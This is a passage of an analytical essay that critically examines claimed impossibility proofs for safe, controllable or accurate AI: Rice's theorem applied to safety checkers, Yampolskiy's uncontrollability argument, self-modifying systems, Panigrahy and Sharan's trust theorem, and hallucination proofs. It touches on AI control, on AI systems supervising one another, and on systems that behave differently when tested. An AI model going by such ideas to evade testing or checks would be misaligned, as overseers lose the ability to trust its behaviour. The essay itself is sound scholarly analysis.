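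The theorem also assumes that the verdict must come before the program runs. Brcic and Yampolskiy include this premise when they describe the theorem as being about preventing harm "by recognizing the intent ahead of time". A guard that watches the program in step 2 can let T run indefinitely and block the harmful act if it comes, without knowing whether T would stop. The guard must be able to recognise the act as harmful and block it, which can be hard. If the act is sending a new program to another computer, the guard faces the original problem again, unless it forbids sending programs.

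### A checker that may refuse

Suppose a hospital programs its drug pumps in a small language. The language has arithmetic, choices and loops, so programmers can write any computation in it. Its only command that affects the patient is "give k units", where k is a fixed whole number. A program is safe if it can never give more than 10 units in total.

A simple checker reads a program's text and calculates an upper limit on the dose:

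- "Give k units" has limit k, and an arithmetic step has limit 0.
- One piece of program followed by another has the sum of their limits.
- A choice between two pieces has the larger of their limits.
- A piece repeated a fixed n times has n times its limit.
- A loop that may go on indefinitely has limit 0 if the piece inside it has limit 0, and otherwise no finite limit.

The checker approves the program if the limit is 10 or less and refuses it otherwise. By these rules, the calculated limit is never lower than the actual dose, so the checker never approves an unsafe program. It also always finishes, because it reads the text once and never runs the program.

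| Program | Limit | Verdict | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 2 units, four times | 8 | approved | safe |
| If the patient weighs over 60 kg, give 6 units, otherwise 4. Then, if over 60 kg, give 4 units, otherwise 6 | 12 | refused | safe, since every patient gets 10 |
| Run T on I, then give 5 units | 5 | approved | safe, whether or not T stops |
| Run T on I, then give 50 units | 50 | refused | safe only if T never stops |

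The last program is the one in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. The checker rejects it for every T, even when T never halts and the program is harmless. Because the checker gives the same answer whether or not T halts, it can't be used to solve the halting problem, and no contradiction follows.

A better checker could consider heavy and light patients separately and approve the second program. But no checker that never approves an unsafe program can approve every safe one. For any such checker, a programmer can write a program D that runs the checker on D's own text, gives 50 units if the checker approves, and otherwise gives nothing. (A standard theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text.) If the checker approved D, D would be unsafe, so the checker doesn't approve it, and D is safe. Anyone who knows that the checker never approves an unsafe program can work out that D is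 safe. The theorem about trusted AI in Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, relies on a similar observation.

How much the refusals matter depends on the programs people want to run, and few people would want to run D. Programmers already accept such refusals in languages like Java, whose type checkers reject some programs that would have run without error, and they write those programs differently. Similarly, the hospital can replace the second program in the table with "give 10 units", which does the same thing and passes.

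### Time limits and tolerated error

Real computers also differ from Turing machines because their memory is finite. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states. If a program runs for more than 2ᵇ steps without outside input, the machine must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The halting problem for such machines is therefore decidable. Checking whether a program does harm within its first million steps on a given input is easier still, because a checker can simulate those steps.

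Testing every input can take too long. If the input is 100 bits long, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. The time hierarchy theorem, which also limits Scriven's predictor, implies that no checker can predict the first n steps of every program in much less time than the programs take. Limiting the time therefore makes the problem decidable, but solving it may still be infeasible in the worst case. Other cases can be easy. For example, the pump checker needs only a moment to approve "give 2 units, four times" for all possible patients.

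One way to allow errors is to let a checker toss coins, as long as it always finishes and gives the right verdict on every program with probability at least 2/3. Pentera, a security company, explains that this doesn't avoid the theorem. Another program could run the checker on every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. If the checker uses 10 tosses, this takes 1,024 runs.

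The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that is wrong about some programs, or an estimate of how often one particular system fails. If testers try a system in 3,000 randomly chosen situations and it never fails, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 such situations. This assumes that people will use the system in situations like those in the test. The estimate is worthless if an adversary looks for the remaining failures or if the system behaves differently during testing.

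### Machines that halt

Melo and colleagues (2025) take the theorem as a reason to change how people build AI. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, they accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet some standard of acceptable behaviour. But developers don't have to use arbitrary models, so Melo and colleagues propose assembling systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations, which yields infinitely many provably aligned systems. They also want every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

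Safe parts make a safe system only if combining them preserves safety. "Give 6 units" is a safe program for the pump, but running it twice exceeds the limit of 10. The designers would need operations such as "give 6 units if the total would then be at most 10, and otherwise do nothing". Any sequence of such operations is safe if the total starts at zero, because each one keeps the total within the limit.

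The requirement to halt achieves less than the title suggests. A checker can find out what an always-halting program does on one input by running it, but no checker can decide for every such program whether it is safe on all inputs. For any program T, one can write a pump program that accepts a number n, runs T for n steps, and gives 50 units if T has stopped by then and nothing otherwise. This pump program always halts, and it is safe on every input if and only if T never stops, so a perfect checker for always-halting programs would solve the halting problem. Halting is enough only if there are finitely many possible inputs, and even then checking them all is often too slow to be practical. A chatbot that stops after a fixed number of words already meets the requirement, whatever it writes. The safety guarantee in Melo and colleagues' proposal must therefore come mostly from the proofs about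 the operations.

### Does a checkable system have to be narrow?

Gumbau Mezquita, of Jaume I University in Spain, argues that restrictions like these make a system lose its generality. He archived the paper, a preprint from June 2026, on Zenodo, a repository that accepts work without peer review, so its proofs need some checking.

He grants that anyone can in principle check a single fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. But he argues that an artificial general intelligence will rewrite itself, so a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration it could become. He relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures.

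Trakhtenbrot's theorem is also about a method that has to work for every sentence. A particular sentence can still be easy to prove for all finite structures at once. For example, every finite queue with at least one person in it has somebody at the front, which we can know without inspecting each queue. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the safety of one carefully designed system is impossible to prove.

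In his other main argument, Gumbau Mezquita represents the rewriting as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. The proof, which applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, is sound. It includes the odd condition that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, but the result holds without this condition, provided the rule changes the status of some programs and not others.

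The preprint then draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe even when the current version is known to be safe. This does not follow. Suppose "safe" means that a program gives some answer on input 0, and suppose the rewriting rule keeps that answer if it is 1 and otherwise makes the program run forever on input 0. This example meets all the conditions of the theorem. But if a program is known to be safe, anyone can run it on input 0 and see whether the answer is 1. The undecidable cases were all programs whose safety was unknown.

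Under some other rules for self-modification, no general method can certify systems in advance. For example, if the next version does on input 0 whatever the current version does on input 1, knowing that the current version answers on input 0 doesn't tell us whether the next version will. But it doesn't follow that all self-modifying systems are impossible to certify.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. A counterexample is a pump controller that rewrites itself but runs a new version only after the pump checker has approved it, and cannot alter the checker. It can go on changing its doses forever, and no version will ever give more than 10 units. Gumbau Mezquita would not call this system general, because he uses "general" to mean capable of unrestricted self-modification. By that definition,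 a machine that could do every human job but installed only approved updates would be narrow. His conclusion needs this definition as a premise, which people who read "general" in the usual way will miss.

He also argues that AI systems cannot solve the problem by supervising one another, because a weak supervisor will miss some violations, and a supervisor strong enough to catch them all is as hard to certify as the system it supervises. The pump checker avoids this dilemma by rejecting some safe programs. It is weak, since it only adds, multiplies and compares, but it never approves an unsafe program, even though programmers can write any computation in the pump language.

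The preprint's most general theorem about practical checking does not cover the pump checker either. It concerns checkers that observe a system's behaviour on a limited, predictable set of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others, so it passes every test. A checker that reads the program, by contrast, can draw conclusions about inputs it has never tried.

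This is still a fair warning about current AI. The behaviour of a large language model depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to derive a proof of safety from them the way the checker derives a limit from a pump program, so developers mostly have to rely on tests. Neither the paper by Melo and colleagues nor Gumbau Mezquita's theorems settle how much ability a system would lose if its designers insisted on proofs, which is an engineering question.

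### Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy borrows a distinction from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky between two uses of "impossible". The word can mean that a mathematical proof rules something out, given certain axioms, or only that the speaker can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he is aiming for proof wherever he can get it. He concludes that the best people can hope for is safer AI, not 100% safe AI, and that this is "not a sufficient level of safety" when the survival of humanity is at stake.

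A serious argument for such a strict standard is that engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone. Small risks also add up. OpEdNews, an opinion site, gives the example of an AI that has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe on each of 500 occasions. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

But by the same arithmetic, falling short of 100% need not make a catastrophe likely. If the risk on each occasion is one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe over all 500 is about 0.05%. Rice's theorem can't be used to estimate the risk. It rules out a perfect general checker, but a system that no checker can certify may still be perfectly safe. To get from the theorem to Yampolskiy's conclusion, one also has to show that people couldn't verify any superintelligence. He might be right, since such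 a system would probably be very complex and nobody has an exact definition of harm to check it against, but these reasons are not part of the proof.

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge the limits of Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability. The proof covers explicit control, in which the machine takes every order literally, and relies on orders that refer to themselves, such as "disobey this order", which the machine obeys by disobeying and disobeys by obeying. They observe that the proof also applies to controlling other people, and even oneself. They say that other kinds of control need more research, such as those in which the machine uses common sense or works out what the person meant.

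Yampolskiy still calls for more funding for safety research. Berlinski (2023), in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, quotes him as writing that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts". Yampolskiy compares his results to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which did not stop mathematicians from working. He also thinks governments should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain kinds of AI.

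### The headlines of autumn 2026

In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check") said in its headline that scientists had proved safe AI impossible. A second Ukrainian site then published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically"). Both attributed the finding to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, but neither gave the study's author, title or date.

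Rice's theorem is the only theorem about checking programs that either article describes, and Rice published it in that journal in 1953. The unnamed study is therefore almost certainly his original paper, which is older than the term "artificial intelligence". RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence") had already used Turing's and Rice's results in September to argue that no AI could fully check another, citing the French magazine *Futura*.

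The 8.4 quadrillion years in the headline come from the travelling salesman problem, not from Rice's theorem. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Thirty cities can be put in about 2.65 × 10³² orders, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 8.4 quadrillion years. That figure applies only to trying every order, which is the slowest way to solve the problem. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, researchers proved in 2004 that they had found the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. The computation was spread over many machines and would have taken one computer about 85 years.

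RBC-Ukraine's article presents both obstacles as limits that even unlimited computing power could not overcome, but the first is a lack of time, which unlimited computing power would remove. The article's example of a safety check has six settings with ten options each, or a million combinations. At the speed the article assumes for the travelling salesman problem, a computer would check them all in a thousandth of a second. The article states Rice's theorem more or less correctly, as a limit on checking arbitrary code, but then applies it to any guarantee about any AI.

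A November essay in OpEdNews draws a similar unsupported conclusion. It correctly says that a universal safety checker is impossible and explains the argument that Alfonseca and colleagues used, but within a few paragraphs it calls this "a proof that alignment is impossible". Aligning a system is a different task from certifying every possible system. The essay ends by recommending that people constrain AI while it acts, which the theorem does not rule out.

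Writers closer to the field make the same mistake. In a paper on AI containment, Haider claims that results such as Gödel's theorem and the halting problem together prove containment impossible, though he counts fully predicting the AI's actions as part of complete control. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Melo and colleagues as evidence that no universal algorithm can guarantee safe behaviour. Melo and colleagues accept this, but their paper is mainly about how to build systems that don't need such an algorithm.

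## A proof that no AI is accurate, trusted and human-level at once

The checker for the hospital's drug pumps had to refuse program D, although anyone who knew that the checker never approves an unsafe program could work out that D was safe. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, presented at the responsible computing conference FORC 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) turn this difference between a system and the people who rely on it into a general theorem. The theorem is true under their definitions, but they define "accurate", "trusted" and "human-level" unusually strictly. The theorem also resembles an older argument that people can do something no machine can, and the standard objection to that argument helps explain why trust is part of the theorem.

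### Lucas and the unprovable formula

A formal system consists of fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving formulas from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write a formula G for any formal system that covers simple arithmetic, such that G is true exactly when the system does not prove G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G. It could then prove that G is false, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if the system is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

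The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so whatever it can prove corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent and covers arithmetic, the machine cannot prove the system's formula G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So the machine cannot do everything a mind can. This holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

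Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas explains that he chose Gödel's theorem over Turing's simpler one because Gödel's shows that G is true as well as unprovable. He also had an answer to Turing's objection that nobody could beat all machines at once. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine has to pick one machine, and Lucas only has to find a fault in that one. He therefore needs only the weaker order of quantifiers, which was not enough for Scriven.

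The trouble is in step 3. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, replied that a person can prove only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. The machine can prove this too, because Gödel's reasoning can itself be carried out in arithmetic. But a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the person has an advantage over the machine only if she knows that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be an exact model of her own mind, she has to know that she herself is consistent.

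According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Putnam raised this objection in conversation with Lucas before the 1961 article appeared. Lucas discussed the premise at length and credited versions of the objection to Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers. Only the popular summary, that Gödel proved minds are not machines, omits the premise.

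Lucas defended the premise by pointing out that an inconsistent system proves every formula, whereas people do not assert everything. He noted that when people notice two of their claims contradict each other, they withdraw one. He also argued that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of consistency within the system, so people could still have good informal reasons to believe in their own consistency. He added that we must assume we are consistent to think at all.

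These are reasons to hope that we are consistent, but Lucas's argument requires us to know it. He admits that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. An assumption could also be false even if we can't think without it. In *Satan stultified* (2003), a reprint of his 1968 reply to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, Lucas agreed that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises.

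Whiteley (1962), in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's argument looked like a "logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his counterexample, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Anyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, which hardly shows that he has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

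### Penrose and the wrong premise

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a new version in 1994. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything I can prove. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is also sound, so I know that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this formula, although by supposition it can prove whatever I can. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures his reasoning.

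The philosopher David Chalmers blamed a different premise, "I know that my reasoning is sound", and argued that it leads to a contradiction. A variant of Whiteley's sentence shows how this can happen. Let W be the sentence "Penrose never believes W". Suppose Penrose knows that all his beliefs are true, and believes whatever he proves. If he believed W, it would be false, so he does not believe it. That makes W true. But he has now proved W, so he does believe it, which is a contradiction.

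The contradiction follows here without any mention of machines, so it does not depend on the hypothesis that Penrose's mind is a machine. By Aristotle's test for false cause, it is not evidence against that hypothesis. Krajewski (2020) likewise explains Penrose's reasoning by an extra premise that Penrose adopted but did not state.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly rejected the second option, while Raatikainen lists Gödel among the critics of Lucas's argument. Both could be right, since Gödel could have believed that minds surpass machines and still denied that the theorem proves it.

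### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid Putnam's objection by making the missing premise a condition of their theorem. They consider a system that receives an instance of a task, such as a program to check, and either answers or abstains by outputting "don't know". They define three properties:

- **Accuracy.** On every instance, the system either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, a wrong answer must have no chance at all of appearing.
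- **Trust.** A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning.** Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system can solve that instance too, with some probability above zero.

According to the theorem, if a system is accurate and some group of people trusts it, then it is not a human-level reasoning system.

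Panigrahy and Sharan's September 2025 version called the first property "safety" and the third "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. Both names are broader than the definitions. A system that gives burglars correct instructions for opening a lock is "safe" in this sense, and so is one that always outputs "don't know". "AGI" suggests competence across many kinds of task, but a system can fail the definition on a single instance of one task. The new names are better, though "human-level" still sounds like general ability rather than a standard that allows no exceptions.

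The definition of trust also changed between the two versions. The 2025 definition did not specify who trusts the system, while the 2026 one ties trust to a group. This makes it clear that the people who can solve the problem are those who trust the system, not humans in general. The 2026 version of the paper also adds a theorem that extends the result from whether programs stop to other facts about what programs do, including whether they do harm. The hospital's program D uses the same construction.

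### The proof

The task is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, which here means it stops on every input. Let A be a system that always finishes and uses no randomness. Let Q be a program that takes no input and runs A on Q's own text. If A answers "well-behaved", Q runs forever. Otherwise Q stops.

1. If A answers "well-behaved", Q runs forever, so the answer is wrong.
2. So if A is accurate, it does not give this answer.
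3. In that case Q stops, so Q is well-behaved.
4. "Not well-behaved" would also be wrong, so A has to abstain.
5. People who trust A assume that it is accurate. By steps 1 to 3, they can prove that Q is well-behaved.
6. They have a provably correct solution that A cannot give, so A is not human-level.

Steps 1 to 3 prove only that *if* A is accurate, Q is well-behaved. This has the same form as Putnam's conditional about G. In step 5, people use their trust in A as a premise to conclude that Q is well-behaved.

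A could prove the same conditional, and its designers could even give it the premise that A is accurate. But if A used that premise to answer "well-behaved", Q would run forever and the answer would be wrong. A is like a predictor who has to announce her prediction to Ismael's box.

A person can answer safely because Q does not react to their answer. Q does not react to a second AI's answer either, so a second AI could also trust A and solve Q. The proof therefore does not show that human minds have a special power, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning.

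### When the proof needs trust

In this simple case, trust is unnecessary and would only save people the wait for A to finish. Since A always finishes, a person can run it on Q and read the output. Q runs forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops if A outputs anything else. Either way, the person can prove the right answer, and A has failed to give it. So if people can run A, it is not human-level in the defined sense, whether or not it is accurate or trusted.

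Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof also covers systems that may run forever, and for these it depends on the assumption that the system is trusted. The proof uses a program R, which takes as input a program P and a step-by-step log T of A's calculations. If T is not a genuine log of A classifying P as well-behaved, R stops. Otherwise, R runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the output.

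Suppose A is accurate. Then every program that A has called well-behaved stops on every input, so R always stops too. But A cannot call R well-behaved. If it did, a genuine record of this would exist. Given R and that record as input, R would run itself on the same input and output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible for a program that stops.

Running A on R would not tell a person whether R is well-behaved, because R has infinitely many possible inputs. To prove that R always stops, the person needs to know that A is right about every program it calls well-behaved, and trust in A supplies this premise.

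One lemma in this proof omits a premise it needs, that A is accurate. As worded, it states that A can never call R well-behaved, but a system that calls every program well-behaved is a counterexample. Given the record of its own approval, R runs itself again and again forever, so it never produces an output and no contradiction arises. The theorem already assumes that A is accurate, so the omission does no more harm than Wantzel's omission of some lemmas.

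### What counts as a human proof

In the general case, the three properties form a minimal inconsistent set if people's proofs do not already assume that the system is accurate. A system can then have any two of them:

| System | Accurate | Trusted | Human-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "don't know" | yes | yes | no |
| Tosses a coin to choose between "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" | no | yes, if somebody wrongly assumes it is accurate | yes |
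| Searches through all proofs from the standard axioms of set theory | yes | no | yes |

The coin-tosser is human-level because it has a one-in-two chance of solving each instance, and the definition requires only some chance. The third system searches for a proof that the program is well-behaved or a proof that it is not, and answers when it finds one. If neither exists, it searches forever, which counts as giving no answer. It is accurate if the axioms prove nothing false about programs, and it is human-level if people accept only proofs from those axioms, which are enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

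Suppose that people start to trust the third system. They can then argue that its version of R is well-behaved, but their argument assumes that the search is accurate, which does not follow from the axioms. If this argument counts as a provably correct solution, the system is no longer human-level, as the theorem predicts. If only proofs from the axioms count, the system is accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

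So the theorem needs the premise that people may use their trust as an axiom in their proofs. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this, writing that trust satisfies the condition that A is accurate. But they also allow trust to rest on tests or experience instead of proof, and then "provably correct" means less than usual. In this weaker sense, someone who assumes a true but unproved conjecture has a one-line proof of it. Someone who reads only the conclusion, that humans can "easily and provably" solve problems the system cannot, would not guess that the proof may start from such an assumption.

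### Being wrong occasionally

If accuracy means being right nearly all the time, the proof fails at step 5. Even if people know that A is wrong about fewer than one in a million of the programs they give it, they cannot infer that A is right about Q. Somebody designed Q to be an exception, so it may well be one.

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax accuracy in a different way, which they call calibration. If A answers "halts" with a nonzero probability, that probability must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. The same goes for "does not halt". They then describe a program that repeatedly runs A on the program's own text, estimates how often A answers "halts", and does the opposite. If A answers "halts" more than half the time, the program has a 99% chance of running forever. If A gives that answer less than half the time, the program has at least a 99% chance of halting.

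| How often A answers "halts" | Range that calibration allows | Actual chance of halting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% to 95% | at most 1% |
| 50% | 25% to 75% | at most 10% |
| 30% | 5% to 55% | at least 99% |
| never | no restriction | at least 99% |

At exactly 50% the program can rarely finish its estimate, so it seldom halts. A is calibrated only in the last row, where it never gives the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains. Their definition would also let A answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but that answer is wrong.

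This relaxation is smaller than it sounds, because it still limits the error on every program, including those written to defeat A. In weather forecasting, calibration means that, on average, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A system could be well calibrated in that sense and still be badly wrong about the program in the table, so the theorem does not limit how good its average performance can be.

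### Partial trust and exceptions

Panigrahy and Sharan let trust differ from person to person, but each person either trusts A or doesn't. Suppose somebody is 95% confident that A is accurate. Since accuracy implies that Q is well-behaved, she should be at least 95% confident of that too. This gives her good reason to believe Q is well-behaved, but it isn't a proof, so A can be human-level without reaching the same conclusion. Someone who trusts A with ordinary business software, but not with programs designed to make it fail, cannot prove anything about Q from that trust either.

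The requirement that a human-level system match people on every instance is also very strict. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it with an analogy to chess. If a supposedly human-level system struggled with positions that most players could solve without much difficulty, it would arguably be missing some part of human reasoning. The argument is persuasive for chess positions, but Q is hard for A only because Q runs A and does the opposite. The requirement would also mean that no individual mathematician is human-level, because each has failed to solve problems that others have solved.

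If "human-level" means solving 99.9% of the problems that people bring to the system, the theorem does not rule out an accurate and trusted human-level system. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser definitions of the three properties could be compatible, and that a system covered by their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that a general-purpose system might be given tasks that involve calls to itself. This could happen if programmers asked an AI to check software that used the same AI, but most such software would not do the opposite of what the AI predicted.

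The designers could also train a new system, A′, to solve Q. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that A′ would have a troublesome program of its own. Lucas made the same reply to people who proposed adding G to the machine's axioms. It is a good reply to anyone who wants a system with no exceptions, but it matters much less to someone who only wants a useful system, because each new exception is a program that hardly anyone needs to check.

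### Time limits and real systems

Another of their results applies even when the question has a time limit, which makes it decidable. For a limit of T steps, the proof uses a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A outputs "no", the program stops at once. Otherwise it runs forever. A "no" well before the limit would be wrong, because the program would then stop in time. So an accurate A cannot answer until nearly T steps have passed. With a limit of a trillion steps and a computer that takes a billion steps per second, A has to run for almost 17 minutes. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop in time.

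The theorem applies most directly to tools that their designers have proved accurate, such as the pump checker, because people can trust these completely. Such a tool has to refuse some safe programs, but the proof supplies only an artificial example, so it takes experience with the tool to find out whether any of them would be useful.

Large language models sometimes give wrong answers, so they are not accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, and the theorem sets no limit on how well they can reason. People trust them mostly because of tests, which can justify high confidence but not the certainty that the human proof requires. The theorem leaves open whether such a model could match people on nearly every problem they care about and make mistakes rarely enough for people to reasonably rely on it.

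## Proofs that language models must fail or make things up

Researchers have offered several proofs that language models will always make mistakes, however much developers improve them. Some conclude that a model must fail at any task above a certain difficulty, and others that it must hallucinate, meaning produce plausible falsehoods. What these proofs rule out depends on how much computing they assume the model can use, whether it may decline to answer, and whether people need it to do the task they prove impossible.

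### The work behind one token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the whole text through a fixed number of layers to produce one new token. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the process.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the number of operations a language model performs to produce each token. The model compares the tokens in the text with one another and represents each by a list of d numbers, so a text of N tokens takes roughly N² × d operations. They report that one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asks it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. They infer that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than it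 performs. According to their theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, a language model "will unavoidably hallucinate". The theorem also covers agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision.

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, under which a computer with more time can solve problems that it could not solve with less. But it compares the computation needed for a whole task with the computation needed for a single token, and a model does more computation as its answer gets longer. One of the proof's examples is listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of two. For k = 10 there are 1,024 such strings, so a model that writes them all out produces more than 10,000 tokens and runs the network more than 10,000 times.

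Another of the paper's examples, multiplying two tables of numbers, stays within the limit for even a single token. If each table has n rows and n columns, the usual method takes n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both tables, so its length N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴. With n = 10, the task takes 1,000 multiplications, while N² is at least 40,000 even before multiplying by d. A model may well get the answer wrong, but not because it performs too few operations.

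Taken literally, the theorem covers even a prompt that asks for the product of two 2 × 2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications. A correct answer would not refute it, because Sikka and Sikka count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination too. This definition makes their conclusion harder to test and less worrying than it sounds.

They also argue that agents cannot check one another's work. They say that to confirm a route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with about 6 × 10¹⁶ others. But they get this number by not letting the agent use bounds or shortcuts. The researchers who proved that their route around Sweden was the shortest cannot have compared it with every other route.

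### Writing out the steps

A network can also fail because it can't do its operations in the right order, and there are much more careful proofs about this. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers that answer as soon as they have read the input. They assumed that the number of digits in each number inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that a circuit of threshold gates can do anything such a transformer can. A threshold gate reports whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but its longest path stays the same length.

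Suppose somebody rearranges five cups thousands of times and asks for their final order. The natural method is to work out the order after each move, but a long enough series has more moves than a transformer has layers. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for series of every length. If they are right, a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can't solve it either.

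Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that such transformers cannot solve perfectly, including solving systems of linear equations, but most of these results also depend on unproved conjectures. The results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer could still solve short cases. Merrill and Sabharwal also state openly that their formal setup does not let the transformer use its own earlier output. This premise becomes hidden only if somebody cites their theorem as a limit on chatbots that work through a problem before answering.

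In a later paper they removed it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, allowed the transformer to write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and read them back before answering. What it can do then depends on how many it may write for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve |
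| About log n | At most those that a computer can solve with about log n memory |
| About n | At least those that a machine with finitely many states can solve, such as the five cups |
| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates an ordinary computer by generating one token for each of the computer's steps and using the text as memory. The network is no deeper, but the model can run it repeatedly. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different proof, and uses rearrangements of five objects as an example.

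These positive results have premises too. They show that a suitable transformer exists, not that training would produce it, and they somewhat idealise the network's parts. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, stress that small choices in how the architecture is described can significantly change its capabilities. Real models can also handle only a limited length of text, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

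*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for any reasonable budget of at least n steps, raising the budget to a slightly higher power, for instance from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. So every such budget leaves some solvable problem out of reach, but no solvable problem is out of reach for every budget, because a transformer with enough steps can imitate any program. The quantifiers come in the same order in the arms race between Scriven's predictor and avoider.

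Sikka and Sikka devote one paragraph to reasoning models, which write many intermediate tokens. They say they "intuitively" don't believe these models overcome the limits, and leave a rigorous analysis for later. Their main reason is that the basic operation is no more powerful than in other language models. This is true, but Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that repeating the operation is enough to solve every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, including those that take n³ steps.

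Their other reason is better. They argue that reasoning models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks, and mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs and about 1.1 trillion with 40. No model or person could write out the 40-disc solution. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes a million multiplications. At one token each, these would fill the largest context windows that Sikka and Sikka mention.

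An agent with access to an ordinary computer can avoid this problem by writing a short program that multiplies the tables in a fraction of a second. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that researchers are combining models with more rigorous tools, and that several models working together can "obviously" do more than one model can. But their theorem also covers agents, so it needs the hidden premise that an agent does all its computing in one pass through the network. The theorem doesn't estimate how long a task a real agent can complete, so people have to measure that.

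### A truth made to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give a proof that puts no limit on computing time. They represent the truth by a function f, which gives exactly one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some question that it answers differently from f. They use the diagonal method, like Turing in his proof about the halting problem:

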